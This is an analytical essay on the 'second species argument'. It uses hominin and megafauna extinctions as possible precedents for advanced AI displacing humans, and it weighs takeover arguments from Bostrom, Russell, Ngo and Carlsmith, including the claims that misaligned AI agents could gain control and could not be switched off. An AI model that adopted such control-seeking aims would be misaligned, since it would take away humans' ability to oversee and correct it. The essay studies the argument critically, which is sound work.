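# Displaced species as a precedent for what advanced AI might do to humans

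## What does it mean to treat AI as a newly arrived species?

The second species argument is a line of reasoning about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), based on natural history. Several other human species were alive when *Homo sapiens* spread out of Africa, and none is left. Many of the largest land animals vanished after people reached their continents, and rats, cats and snakes that travelled with people to islands have wiped out birds there. Proponents of the argument conclude that if AI systems come to surpass humans in the abilities that made humans dominant, humans may end up in the position of the Neanderthals or the island birds.

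Treating AI as a newly arrived species means forecasting its effects from past cases. A *reference class* is a set of past events similar enough to a future event that their outcomes can guide a forecast of it. The *base rate* is the share of events in the class that had a given outcome. Suppose a builder promises a family a new kitchen in six weeks, and the family learns that fourteen of twenty recent kitchens in the neighbourhood took at least a month longer than promised. That base rate of 70% is a sensible starting point before the family looks at the builder's plan. But the family has to decide which kitchens count. If its house is a century old, and all six kitchens in old houses ran late, the narrower class gives a base rate of 100%, though from only six cases. The family can't tell from the list of kitchens alone which class is right. It also needs some idea of why kitchens run late.

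In the cases from natural history, the *newcomer* is the species or population that arrives with new capabilities, and the *incumbent* is the one already there. *Displacement* is an incumbent's loss of numbers, range, resources or control to a newcomer, with extinction as the extreme form. *Marginalization* occurs when an incumbent survives but no longer decides its own future. Some cases may support a forecast that people will lose control of their affairs but give little support to a forecast that AI will kill everyone.

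### Classing AI by what it is, or by what its arrival amounts to

The obvious reference class for AI is technology, because AI is software that companies write, run on chips and sell. That puts it with the steam engine, the telephone and the pocket calculator, none of which drove humans to extinction or took control from them. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the Berkeley computer scientist Russell (2019) describes a crude version of this inference, which he thinks hardly merits refutation, that machines have never killed millions of people, so by induction they never will. He is right to reject the claim that they never will, because a run of harmless cases cannot show that a harmful one is impossible.

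A record of harmless technologies can still show that harm is rare. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of a first failure, puts the chance that the next case is harmful at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* harmless ones. After ninety-eight harmless technologies, that is about 1%. The figure depends on how finely technologies are divided (the telephone could count as one or as thirty), but it stays low on any reasonable count. Anyone who thinks technology is the right reference class for AI should therefore be fairly calm.

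One can also classify an event by what it would amount to if it happened. When the first online booksellers opened, a bookshop owner could not have found earlier websites that had ruined bookshops, but could have learned a good deal from the thousands of shops that had faced a rival with lower prices and far more stock. AI might be similar. It may be the first machine of its kind, but its arrival may also be another case of a more capable population entering a world that already has an incumbent, which has happened many times.

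In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt gives a reason to prefer the second way of classing AI. Some people object to using historical base rates because technology has made the present too different from the past. Steinhardt replies that base rates help to identify what is new. Technology can't by itself raise the risk far above its historical level, because people have developed a great many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe of the kind he counts. A technology would be worrying if it shared properties with things that have caused catastrophes. The common causes he lists for the extinction of species include invasive species and humans.

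Freitas-Groff (2023), who surveyed possible reference classes for AI risk, calls the species comparison a common analogy in arguments about superhuman AI. He justifies it on the grounds that most of these arguments concern intelligence or sudden jumps in capability and don't depend on anything specific to computers, so if they are sound, they should also hold for intelligent animals. But he also notes that the biological causes of extinction may differ from whatever would make AI dangerous.

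Narayanan and Kapoor reject the reference class outright in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider animal extinctions alongside the industrial revolution and mass-casualty accidents, and conclude that none of them helps forecasters judge the central uncertainties, which are whether anyone can develop superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They seem clearly right about the first, since the fate of the Neanderthals is no evidence about whether engineers will succeed in building such a machine. The species record can therefore yield at most an estimate of the chance of displacement *given* that a more capable population arrives. Whether they are right about the second is less clear. Past arrivals might be evidence about loss of control if AI's arrival resembled them in whatever produced their outcomes, and we have to look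 at the cases to find out what that was.

### The argument in premises

Set out as an inference from past cases, the second species argument runs as follows.

1. AI will form a population of autonomous agents more capable than humans.
2. Incumbents have often fared badly when more capable populations arrived.
3. AI's arrival resembles those cases in the respects that mattered.
4. So humans should expect a substantial risk of displacement.

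Treating AI as a newly arrived species means treating it as a population of agents, or many systems that pursue goals on their own and outdo humans at the tasks humans rely on to keep control of the world. The word "species" is used loosely, since AI systems do not breed and biologists would not class them as organisms. A program that only answered questions would not count as a newcomer, even if its answers were far better than ours.

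Premise 1 is a prediction about engineering, and the fossil record provides no evidence for or against it. Premise 2 is a claim about history that archaeologists and ecologists can check. The analogy depends on premise 3, and most critics dispute it by replying that people design AI, that AI depends on people, or that it has no use for human food or habitat.

The conclusion follows only with some probability, and any doubt about the premises makes it less certain. For example, someone who gives premise 1 even odds and estimates a base rate of 40% from the record (both numbers are invented) would put the risk of displacement by this route at 20% if the resemblance were complete. The risk is lower if past newcomers did their damage through some feature that AI will lack, and higher if AI has some dangerous feature that no animal ever had. Premise 3 is therefore better treated as a question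 of how much of the base rate applies to AI than as a yes-or-no question.

Another version of the argument relies on a cause instead of a frequency. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), start from the observation that when humans and other animals want the same land, humans tend to get it. They attribute this to superior cognitive abilities. They argue that if another "species" with abilities superior to ours appeared, humans would lose control over the future and the future would lose most of its value, and that AI is going to be that species. This argument depends on a single case, ours, and on correctly identifying why humans came to dominate. The same entry lists a rival explanation, that humans owe their dominance more to culture and stored knowledge than to individual brains. The step from losing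 control to losing most of the future's value also needs its own defence, since a world under someone else's control might conceivably be a good one, and the first person to work out the comparison at length thought it would be.

### From Butler's letter to the gorilla problem

In June 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, later famous as a novelist. Butler treats machinery as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever and shaped by human preference instead of natural selection. He asks what creature will succeed humans as masters of the earth and answers that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

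Butler expects humans to be marginalized, but comfortably. They will become to the machines "what the horse and the dog are to man", and will probably be better off tame than they were wild, since the machines will need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. If mankind died out, the machines would be as badly off as people would be without animals, or worse. Butler concedes that this dependence might end if machines ever came to reproduce by themselves. His example of extinction is the clock, which he thinks watches may entirely replace. Yet the letter goes on to demand the immediate destruction of every machine, and Butler adds that if this is impossible, that proves human servitude has already begun.

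Alan Turing took up the theme on BBC radio in 1951. He said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do, and that even if they could keep it subservient by switching off the power now and then, they should feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared the danger to the possibility that humans "might be superseded by the pig or the rat". People didn't worry about that, he said, because they had lived with pigs and rats for so long without the animals growing much more intelligent. He thought the danger from machines was closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years. Long and peaceful coexistence is good evidence about rats because they stay much as they are, but it is poor evidence about something whose abilities people are working to increase. In a second talk, Turing said that we should expect the machines to take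 control at some stage, and he referred listeners to *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler had reworked his letter.

How seriously Butler and Turing meant this is open to dispute. In *Mocking AI Panic*, published in IEEE Spectrum, Proudfoot reads Turing as following Butler in mocking the fear of machines out of control. A joke can contain a good argument, but anyone who cites the two men as early alarmists should mention that they may have been making fun of that fear.

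The modern versions are meant seriously. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014), a philosopher then at Oxford, compares humans with gorillas. He argues that humans dominate other animals because they have cleverer brains, even though some animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws. As a result, the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If machines surpassed human brains in general intelligence, the fate of humans would similarly depend on what the machines did.

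The gorilla comparison is strictly an argument about dependence, and it leaves open whether the dependent party does well or badly. If every government with gorillas in its forests banned logging and poaching and enforced the ban, the gorillas would be safe but just as dependent on human decisions as before. The comparison alone therefore supports a forecast of marginalization. A forecast of extinction needs a further premise about what the newcomer wants, or about what it does incidentally to the incumbent's surroundings. Bostrom sometimes draws the darker version too. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of him, reports that he contrasts humans, who dominate the planet, with gorillas, which are close to annihilation. This claim about outcomes needs more support than the claim about dependence.

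Russell named the comparison the "gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy among machines much more intelligent than they are, so he too frames the problem in terms of control. Campanella (2024), in the *Taipei Times*, recounts how the gorillas' ancestors, about ten million years ago, gave rise by pure chance to the lineage that led to humans, and so to the marginalization of gorillas. Humans who build a machine that outsmarts them would be doing the same thing on purpose. This is meant as a warning, but it also shows a difference between the cases, because people who act on purpose can take precautions. Bostrom makes this point when he says that humans have the advantage of the first move.

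The name "second species argument" comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo 2020) begins with the worry that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can.) Ngo notes that this version of the worry rests on several vague concepts and intuitions, and he replaces it with four claims. He thinks that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; that their goals will be *misaligned*, meaning different from those their developers intended; and that such AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

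Each claim assumes the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. Ngo gives no figures, but four steps at 80% each would come to about 41%. He is most confident that people will build superintelligent AI, next that misaligned agents of this sort would gain control, then that the goals would be misaligned, and least confident that the systems would be agents with large-scale goals. On that last claim, he concedes that he may have relied too much on the human example. He writes that humans succeeded through both intelligence and a "relentless drive to survive and thrive". This weakens the version of the argument that rests on past cases, because every newcomer in the fossil record had such a drive. Natural selection gives one to anything that lasts, so the record contains no evidence of what a capable newcomer without it would do.

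Ngo uses human history to show how much intelligence matters, but he doesn't count newly arrived species or estimate how often they cause harm. His argument doesn't depend on whether invasive species have ever harmed anything.

### Illustration and evidence

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the shortest version of the argument in *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024). His premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and he concludes, "That's scary." He admits that this is "very far from airtight logic", but he values it as an intuition pump, a story that draws out a judgement without proving it, and uses it when he has two sentences to explain AI risk. In a footnote, he says that with more time he might add that if superintelligent AIs ended up with goals in conflict with human interests, nobody could stop them. This addition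 matters because the word "species" alone leads a listener to assume that the goals would conflict.

Carlsmith is uneasy about that effect because the image suggests a story of conflict between species. He points out that species also meet in other ways, and gives the example of a filmmaker who dived every day to visit an octopus until she trusted him. He doesn't think such trust is generally safe, and also describes a man who lived among grizzly bears for thirteen summers until one of them ate him. Neither story involves displacement. Most encounters between species don't, but people overlook them once someone mentions Neanderthals.

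An illustration needs only one clear case to show that something can happen, or to refute a claim that it can't. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, and that by Kelly's reasoning nobody could call humans smarter than chimpanzees. That conclusion would be little comfort to animals that survive only because humans allow it. In a talk quoted by AI Impacts, Bostrom responds similarly to people who say that one could always switch a dangerous machine off. He asks why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals didn't switch off humanity. Neither reply depends on how many other species have lived undisturbed beside more intelligent ones.

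An illustration can also deserve some attention without settling how likely the danger is. Ngo borrows an example from Russell in which humanity receives a message that aliens will land within the century. People might doubt both the message and the aliens' hostility and still think the matter worth a great deal of preparation. But Ngo thinks that if the probability of catastrophe really were much less than 1%, something would probably be wrong with the concepts, and they would need repair before anyone worked on making AI safer. So even someone persuaded by the illustration needs a rough idea of the probability, and may be tempted to estimate it from the same cases that made the illustration vivid.

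The usual examples of displaced species can't supply a base rate as they stand. Gorillas, chimpanzees and Neanderthals appear in these arguments because things went badly for them, so a list of such cases would show harm every time, however rare harm was overall. AI Impacts gives the sort of pair that these lists leave out. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but it isn't clear that elephants have dominated moths in any sense. To get a base rate, someone has to define in advance what counts as the arrival of a more capable population, and then include every arrival that fits, even the uneventful ones. They also have to decide whether a newcomer that killed off a hundred species counts as a hundred cases or one, and which outcome they are counting. Gorillas, for example, are still alive, so they would count as survivors in a table of extinctions but as a loss in a table of marginalization.

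## What happened to other human species when Homo sapiens spread?

The disappearance of the other human species is the most common example in the second species argument, because those species were more like present-day people than any other animals in the record. Biologists call them *hominins*, meaning members of the human lineage after its split from the chimpanzee lineage. Around 100,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens*, the only hominin alive today, shared the world with the Neanderthals of Europe and western Asia, the Denisovans of Asia, and probably two small-bodied island species, *Homo floresiensis* on Flores in Indonesia and *Homo luzonensis* on Luzon in the Philippines. *Homo erectus*, a much older species, had only recently vanished from Java, if it had vanished at all.

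Five other human species died out and only Homo sapiens survived, but nobody has shown that Homo sapiens met three of the five. It can hardly have caused the end of a species it never met, so the pattern is less clear than it looks.

### Last known dates and evidence of contact

*H. erectus* had probably gone from Java before *H. sapiens* got there, while *H. floresiensis* disappeared at roughly the time people were crossing the islands towards Australia. Geologists now date the youngest *H. erectus* fossils, from Ngandong on Java, to between 117,000 and 108,000 years ago. The youngest *H. floresiensis* bones are about 60,000 years old, and the most recent stone tools found with the species are about 50,000 years old. *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins* (van Holstein and Foley, 2024) lists published last appearances of about 30,000 years ago for *H. erectus*, 20,000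 for *H. floresiensis* and 40,000 for Neanderthals, which would mean that all three lived alongside *H. sapiens* for a long time, but the first two figures are out of date.

Species usually outlive their last known fossils, so van Holstein and Foley try to correct the extinction dates by estimating how often each species left fossils. On average, their estimates are 150,000 to 270,000 years later than the published dates. For individual species, the correction can be badly wrong. It dates the Neanderthals' extinction to about 10,000 years ago, some 30,000 years after the last known evidence of them, in a region archaeologists have searched very thoroughly.

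*H. luzonensis* is known only from a few teeth and bones, which are at least 50,000 years old and have yielded no DNA. There is no evidence that it ever met *H. sapiens*.

*Homo sapiens* certainly interbred with Denisovans, because many people in Asia and Oceania carry some Denisovan DNA. It is less clear when the Denisovans died out. *The archaeology of climate change*, a review, dates the extinction of both Denisovans and Neanderthals to about 47,000 years ago, at the end of an abrupt cold period and just as *H. sapiens* was dispersing widely. But Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024), in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, infer that the interbreeding with Denisovans came after interbreeding with Neanderthals, which they date to between 49,000 and 45,000 years ago. Some Denisovans were therefore still alive around then or later, but how much later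 is unknown.

### Neanderthals and the people who met them

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years before disappearing about 40,000 years ago. Sümer and colleagues estimate that *H. sapiens* reached Europe more than 45,000 years ago, which means the two species overlapped there for at least 5,000 years. An earlier estimate of the overlap, in *A genome sequence from a modern human skull over 45,000 years old*, was 3,000 to 5,000 years.

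The replacement also happened at different times in different places. According to *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution*, Neanderthals survived in southern Iberia until perhaps 36,000 years ago, in areas that *H. sapiens* had not yet colonized. Such late dates are contested. Shao, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, count about 100 Iberian sites with the kind of tools Neanderthals made, but consider only a dozen likely to be younger than 42,000 years, pending further checks.

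Earlier groups of *H. sapiens* had also reached the Levant, more than 100,000 years ago. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) reports that these lineages are now believed to have died out. Some of these people, or their predecessors, had children with Neanderthals as early as 250,000 to 200,000 years ago. Even some of the people who entered Europe in the final wave left no descendants. Sümer and colleagues sequenced DNA from six individuals who lived at Ranis in Germany about 45,000 years ago and compared it with the genome of a woman from Zlatý kůň, 230 kilometres away in Czechia. She was a fifth- or sixth-degree relative of two of them. Their whole population had only a few hundred breeding members and left no detectable ancestry in any later people.

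Those failures are evidence against any simple account in which the more capable species arrives and the other disappears. For much of the time, the newcomer was the one that died out after contact. An analyst who looks only at the last wave, which succeeded, will miss this.

*Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals certainly met, because they had children together. Living people outside Africa derive 2–3% of their ancestry from Neanderthals. As recently as 2004, a modelling paper was titled *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion into Europe*, but ancient DNA has since overturned that view.

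Geneticists date the interbreeding from the lengths of the inherited segments. A child of a Neanderthal and a *H. sapiens* parent has whole chromosomes of each kind. In every later generation, parental chromosomes swap pieces as they pass to the offspring, so the Neanderthal segments get shorter at a roughly known rate. In living people they are so short that early attempts at dating gave a range of 86,000 to 37,000 years ago, according to *An Extended Admixture Pulse Model Reveals the Limitations to Human–Neandertal Introgression Dating*. The Ranis people lived much closer to the interbreeding, and their segments show that it took place 56 to 98 generations before their time. Using 29 years per generation and a radiocarbon date for one of the bones, Sümer and colleagues arrive at 49,000 to 45,000 years ago. Shao and colleagues cite another recent estimate of 50,500 to 43,500 years ago, which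 agrees well with this range.

This single episode, which may have lasted for several generations, accounts for the Neanderthal ancestry that all non-Africans share. Humans and Neanderthals also interbred later. People who lived at Bacho Kiro in Bulgaria and Peștera cu Oase in Romania, between about 44,000 and 40,000 years ago, had Neanderthal ancestors within the previous 10 to 20 generations. But these groups, too, contributed little or nothing to later populations.

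### Competition

*Living on the edge* says the most commonly accepted explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction is that they lost a competition for food with *Homo sapiens*. A species' *niche* is the set of resources and conditions it needs and the way it uses them. *Competitive exclusion* occurs when one species eliminates another by using the same limiting resources more effectively.

The textbook equations show that *H. sapiens* could have displaced Neanderthals with little contact and without attacking them. Let *N* be the number of Neanderthals and *S* the number of *H. sapiens* in a region where both eat the same food, and let *K* be the total population the region could feed if everyone lived as Neanderthals did. Neanderthal numbers grow each year by *rN*(1 − (*N* + *S*)/*K*), where *r* is their growth rate when food is plentiful. *H. sapiens* follows the same equation with its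 own, larger *K*. Once the combined population passes the Neanderthal *K*, Neanderthals decline every year while *H. sapiens* continues to grow.

The larger the advantage *H. sapiens* has, the faster Neanderthals disappear. Suppose *r* is 0.8% a year and *H. sapiens* can support 5% more people on the same land. Once the land is full, Neanderthals decline by 0.04% a year, and a population of 10,000 takes about 23,000 years to fall to its last member. With an advantage of 25%, it takes about 4,600 years. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why modellers have to assume that *H. sapiens* was considerably better at getting food from the land if Neanderthals are to disappear as quickly as they did.

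Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, combined archaeological sites with climate simulations to work out where Neanderthals and *H. sapiens* could each have lived during warm and cold phases. The two niches were similar. As *H. sapiens* expanded, Neanderthals retreated southwards in south-western Europe, even though the climate would have allowed Neanderthals to stay. Banks and colleagues conclude that competition drove the retreat, but their method gives stronger evidence that the two groups could have competed than that they did.

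In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020), the climate physicist Axel Timmermann simulated Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* moving across Eurasia during the rapid climate swings of the last ice age. The two groups competed for food, and a small fraction of them interbred. Timmermann switched climate change, interbreeding and competition on or off and compared the results with the archaeological record. In the model, abrupt climate change mattered regionally, especially in northern Europe, but did not eliminate Neanderthals overall. The model produced a realistic extinction only when he made *H. sapiens* considerably better at exploiting scarce food. In a statement from the IBS Center for Climate Physics, which he directs, Timmermann calls this the first major extinction that our species caused.

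That conclusion is strong for a model in which the modeller sets the advantage. The result shows that a large advantage would suffice, and that nothing else does within this model's equations, but it doesn't identify the advantage. The institute suggests better hunting, stronger resistance to disease or higher fertility, but the last two have little to do with the capabilities that worry people about AI. Direct violence has even less support. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* notes that researchers have not substantiated proposals of direct confrontation between the two groups.

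### Small numbers and bad luck

*Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) tested whether small numbers alone could have caused Neanderthals to die out. To avoid building in a disadvantage, the study gave its simulated Neanderthals the birth and death rates of modern hunter-gatherers and left out *H. sapiens*. It simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 people over 10,000 years, ten times for each setting, using software that conservation biologists apply to endangered animals.

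Inbreeding alone created a risk of extinction only for populations that started at 50 people, assuming they carried as many harmful recessive genes as modern humans do. Allee effects were far more dangerous. These are the difficulties that come with low density, such as finding a mate or enough helpers to hunt and raise children. In the model, the fraction of women who give birth in a year is *pN*/(*N* + *A*), where *p* is the fraction who would give birth without these difficulties, *N* is the population and *A* measures how severe the difficulties are. Vaesen and colleagues set *p* at 0.33, or one birth every three years. Populations that started at 1,000 always died out once *A* reached 301, which lowers the fraction at that size to about 0.25, or one birth every four years. Average intervals among present-day hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so a four-year interval is quite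 ordinary.

Nobody has measured *A* for any human population, but the model shows that the margin was thin, and equally thin for small groups of *H. sapiens*. The genomes support this. Long stretches where both copies of a chromosome match indicate recent inbreeding or a tiny population, and they make up 7.0% of the genome of a late Neanderthal from Vindija in Croatia. Sümer and colleagues found 5.2% and 7.2% in their two best-preserved genomes from an early *H. sapiens* population that also died out.

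Chance can lead one species to replace another even without a shortage of mates. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) treats Neanderthals and *H. sapiens* as exact equals. In its simulation, bands die out at random, and a copy of another band from the same region replaces each one. The proportions of the two species drift until only one remains. Because the African population was larger, more bands moved into Europe than out of it. If *H. sapiens* died out in Europe, another group would eventually arrive and the process would start again, but Neanderthals had few or no bands elsewhere that could do the same. Their replacement was therefore only a matter of time. Kolodny and Feldman offer this as a null hypothesis against which to test other explanations, and find that they can't reject it under a wide range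 of assumptions.

Small numbers alone don't easily explain when Neanderthals died out. They had lived in small populations for perhaps 300,000 years. If bad luck was equally likely to wipe them out at any point in that time, the chance of it happening in the 5,000 years after *H. sapiens* arrived in Europe was about one in sixty. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that the newcomers settled between Neanderthal groups and cut them off from one another, which made every problem of small numbers worse. On this account, *H. sapiens* hastened the Neanderthals' extinction without being better than them at anything.

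### Climate

Climate also doesn't easily explain why Neanderthals disappeared when they did, since they had lived through many cold periods. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* estimates that the area of land that suited them shrank over tens of thousands of years. Around the time they disappeared, it was about as small as at three earlier low points, roughly 65,000, 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, all of which they had survived. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* finds that suitable territory held steady or grew while the population fell.

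In 2020, Raia and colleagues made the best-known case for climate as a cause of these extinctions. They argued that *H. erectus*, *H. heidelbergensis* and the Neanderthals each lost much of their suitable climate shortly before dying out, but acknowledged that competition with *H. sapiens* probably made matters worse for the Neanderthals.

Two recent models combine climate with population size. In one, Shao and colleagues simulated Iberia between 50,000 and 38,000 years ago, running the model a thousand times for each set of assumptions. With high or moderate growth rates and population densities, Neanderthals survived both severe cold phases. With low ones, about 100 people survived in coastal refuges, and the population died out in 10% of runs, mostly during the first cold phase, before *H. sapiens* arrived. Shao and colleagues conclude that Neanderthals were already in decline. But the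 high-population version best matched the distribution of archaeological sites, and they set it aside largely because such a population would not have died out. To that extent, the model's assumption that Neanderthals were weak is based on their extinction, so it can't also explain why they went extinct.

*Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal*, a 2025 preprint, finds that changes in how many people the land could feed do not explain Neanderthal extinction across Europe. The arrival of *H. sapiens* made extinction more likely, even without any built-in advantage, and the connections between groups mattered most.

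Specialists seem to have moved the same way. Shao and colleagues cite a survey in which most researchers regarded demography as the main cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance but disagreed about the role of climate and competition. *H. sapiens* probably contributed, since its arrival distinguishes the last cold period from those that Neanderthals survived. It is far less certain that it did so by being more capable, and even if it did, the advantage may not have been intelligence.

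### Does absorption count as extinction?

Neanderthals might also have disappeared through interbreeding. Amadei and colleagues model Neanderthal tribes of constant size that periodically receive a few *H. sapiens* immigrants from an effectively unlimited population. Neither species has any advantage. If immigrants make up a fraction *x* of the tribe each time, the Neanderthal share of the genes after *j* rounds is (1 − *x*)^*j*. With *x* at one-fifteenth and one round every 150 years, it takes about 77 rounds, or roughly 11,500 years, before 99% of the tribe carry only the *H. sapiens* version of a given gene. Over the range of values they consider reasonable, the process takes 10,000 to 30,000 years.

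If Neanderthals had disappeared entirely through interbreeding with Homo sapiens, none of them need have starved or died childless because of the newcomers. A biologist would still record an extinction, though the people living through it might have noticed only intermarriage. This would count as displacement, because Neanderthals would have ceased to exist as a separate population, but it is very different from everybody dying without leaving children. A forecaster worried about that outcome shouldn't count cases of interbreeding as evidence for it, especially as people and AI systems cannot have children together.

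The DNA suggests that absorption played a small part. If it had been the main process, the last Neanderthals should have had mostly *H. sapiens* ancestry. The Vindija individual, one of the last, had only about 2%, less than a Neanderthal from the Altai mountains who lived some 80,000 years earlier. Amadei and colleagues reply that mixing was uneven and that such individuals came from isolated groups. If so, some groups still ended in another way. The Neanderthal ancestry of living people also comes from one early episode, and the mixed communities known from later Europe left few or no descendants. Most Neanderthals of the final millennia therefore seem to have no living descendants. "Extinct, with some earlier interbreeding" describes them better than "absorbed". Too few Denisovan remains exist to say whether the same is true of Denisovans.

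### The longer record and the strength of each case

If competition between species drives extinction, extinction rates should rise when more species are alive. Van Holstein and Foley tested this on hominin fossils spanning millions of years. For hominins as a whole, they found no clear relationship, which is consistent with climate playing a larger role. But in our own genus, *Homo*, extinction rates were lower when more species were alive. In the two models that allow for gaps in the fossil record, the probability of this pattern was above 99%.

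They know of no other group of organisms with this pattern. One explanation they give is that a single innovative species replaced several older ones at about the same time, as *H. sapiens* may have done, so that a run of extinctions coincided with falling diversity. They say they cannot rule out a coincidence of climate-driven extinctions, because their models did not test climate against diversity as an explanation. The old dates are also a problem, because they place *H. erectus* among the species that vanished late, while the newer dates put its end on Java some 60,000 years or more before the Neanderthals'. The signal is also much weaker (about 77%) in the model that does not account for missing fossils. The analysis makes replacement by *H. sapiens* a reasonable hypothesis, but it adds little to the evidence for any particular species.

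The grades below are for evidence that *H. sapiens* caused or hastened the end of each species, by whatever means.

| Species | Last known date | Evidence of contact | Evidence that *H. sapiens* caused its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals | About 40,000 years ago, possibly 36,000 in southern Iberia | Conclusive, from DNA | Moderate: the timing fits and several models agree that the arrival raised the risk, but the mechanism is disputed |
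| Denisovans | Uncertain, but some were alive around or after 49,000–45,000 years ago | Conclusive, from DNA | Weak: they met, but the date and circumstances of the end are unknown |
| *H. floresiensis* | Bones about 60,000 years ago, tools about 50,000 | None direct | Weak: the timing is suggestive |
| *H. luzonensis* | At least 50,000 years ago | None | Very weak: too few remains to judge |
| Late *H. erectus* | About 117,000–108,000 years ago on Java | None | Very weak: it had probably gone before *H. sapiens* reached Java |

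## Did the arrival of humans wipe out the large animals?

The second species argument also draws on the large animals that vanished as people spread across the world. Many more species died out than in the hominin case, and most were prey for humans, not rivals. Biologists usually define *megafauna*, or large animals, as those weighing about 44 kg or more as adults. Barnosky (2008), in *Megafauna Biomass Tradeoff as a Driver of Quaternary and Future Extinctions*, estimates that about half of the mammal species of that size died out between roughly 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. Freitas-Groff uses the share of megafauna lost soon after humans arrived as one of the inputs to his AI estimate, so it matters whether humans were the cause.

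### Losses by continent

Australia and the Americas lost most of their large mammals, while Africa kept most of its own. The table gives Barnosky's counts of genera (groups of closely related species). Some of the dates are also his, and the others come from *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, a more recent review by the Aarhus University ecologists Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024).

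| Continent | Genera of large mammals lost | *H. sapiens* present | Main period of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 14 of 16 (88%) | By 50,000 years ago, perhaps 65,000 | 60,000–40,000 years ago |
| South America | 50 of 60 (83%) | By 14,600 years ago | 12,000–8,000 years ago |
| North America | 34 of 47 (72%) | By about 15,000 years ago, perhaps 23,000 | 13,500–11,500 years ago |
| Eurasia | 9 of 26 (35%) | In the south by 50,000 years ago, in the north by about 45,000 | In the north, 48,000–23,000 and 14,000–10,000 years ago |
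| Africa | 10 of 48 (21%) | Evolved there | Scattered |

These figures include genera that survived elsewhere, such as the horse, which disappeared from North America but not Eurasia. Counts also vary with how the animals are classified. *Expanding the Zooarchaeology by Mass Spectrometry reference library for North American mammals* puts the North American loss at about 38 genera.

The dates of human arrival are less certain than the extinctions. *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular phylogeny* gives 65,000 years ago as the earliest date for human arrival in Australia, and reports that nearly 90% of the continent's species over 44 kg had died out by about 46,000 years ago. If both dates are right, people and giant marsupials may have shared Australia for almost 20,000 years. In 2008, Barnosky wrote that the extinctions in North America coincided with the first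 hunters of the Clovis culture, about 13,000 years ago. Fossil footprints in New Mexico have since suggested that people were there some 10,000 years earlier.

The losses fell overwhelmingly on the largest species. On the continents, according to Svenning and colleagues' figures, fewer than 1% of mammal species weighing under a kilogram have died out in the last 129,000 years. The share rises to about a third for species between 45 and 100 kg, and to 55% for those between 100 kg and a tonne. Of the 57 plant-eating species that weighed a tonne or more, 11 are left, including three species of elephant, four of rhinoceros, and the hippopotamus.

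### The evidence for a human cause

If the climate killed the large animals, it is unclear why they died out in the last ice age when their ancestors had survived many others. For about a million years, the Earth has gone in and out of deep glacial periods roughly every 100,000 years. Some earlier ones were colder than the last, and they also had abrupt temperature swings. Elephants and their relatives lived through all of this, in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, and then disappeared from both. Svenning and colleagues point out that when earlier climate changes did cause extinctions, they killed off trees and shellfish and didn't affect large animals disproportionately. The researchers know of no other episode in the last 66 million years in which extinctions were so concentrated among large animals.

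The timing also points to people. The extinctions came at very different times in different places, whereas a change in the world's climate should have caused them at about the same time everywhere, or at least in step with local conditions. Where no earlier hominin had lived, the well-dated extinctions always fall around or after the arrival of *H. sapiens*. That test is fairly easy to pass, since even an extinction 10,000 years after people arrived would count. A fungus that grows in the dung of large plant-eaters provides more precise evidence. It sheds spores into lakes, and when the animals disappear, so do the spores, so researchers can date the layer of mud in which this happens. At an Australian site the spores declined about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was not changing much. In eastern North America the decline began before the sharp cooling that many researchers blame for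 the extinctions. The evidence is less clear in south-eastern Brazil and at one of two sites in the Peruvian Andes, where the decline overlapped with a change in climate.

Islands provide the clearest cases, because many stayed uninhabited until long after the ice age ended. Large animals disappeared from the Antilles about 4,000 years ago, from New Caledonia about 3,000 years ago and from Madagascar about 1,000 years ago. The moas of New Zealand, giant flightless birds, survived until about 600 years ago. Polynesian settlers had arrived only a century or so earlier, and the ice age had ended too long before to explain the extinction. Mammoths survived on remote Wrangel Island in the Arctic for thousands of years after the main wave of extinctions on the mainland.

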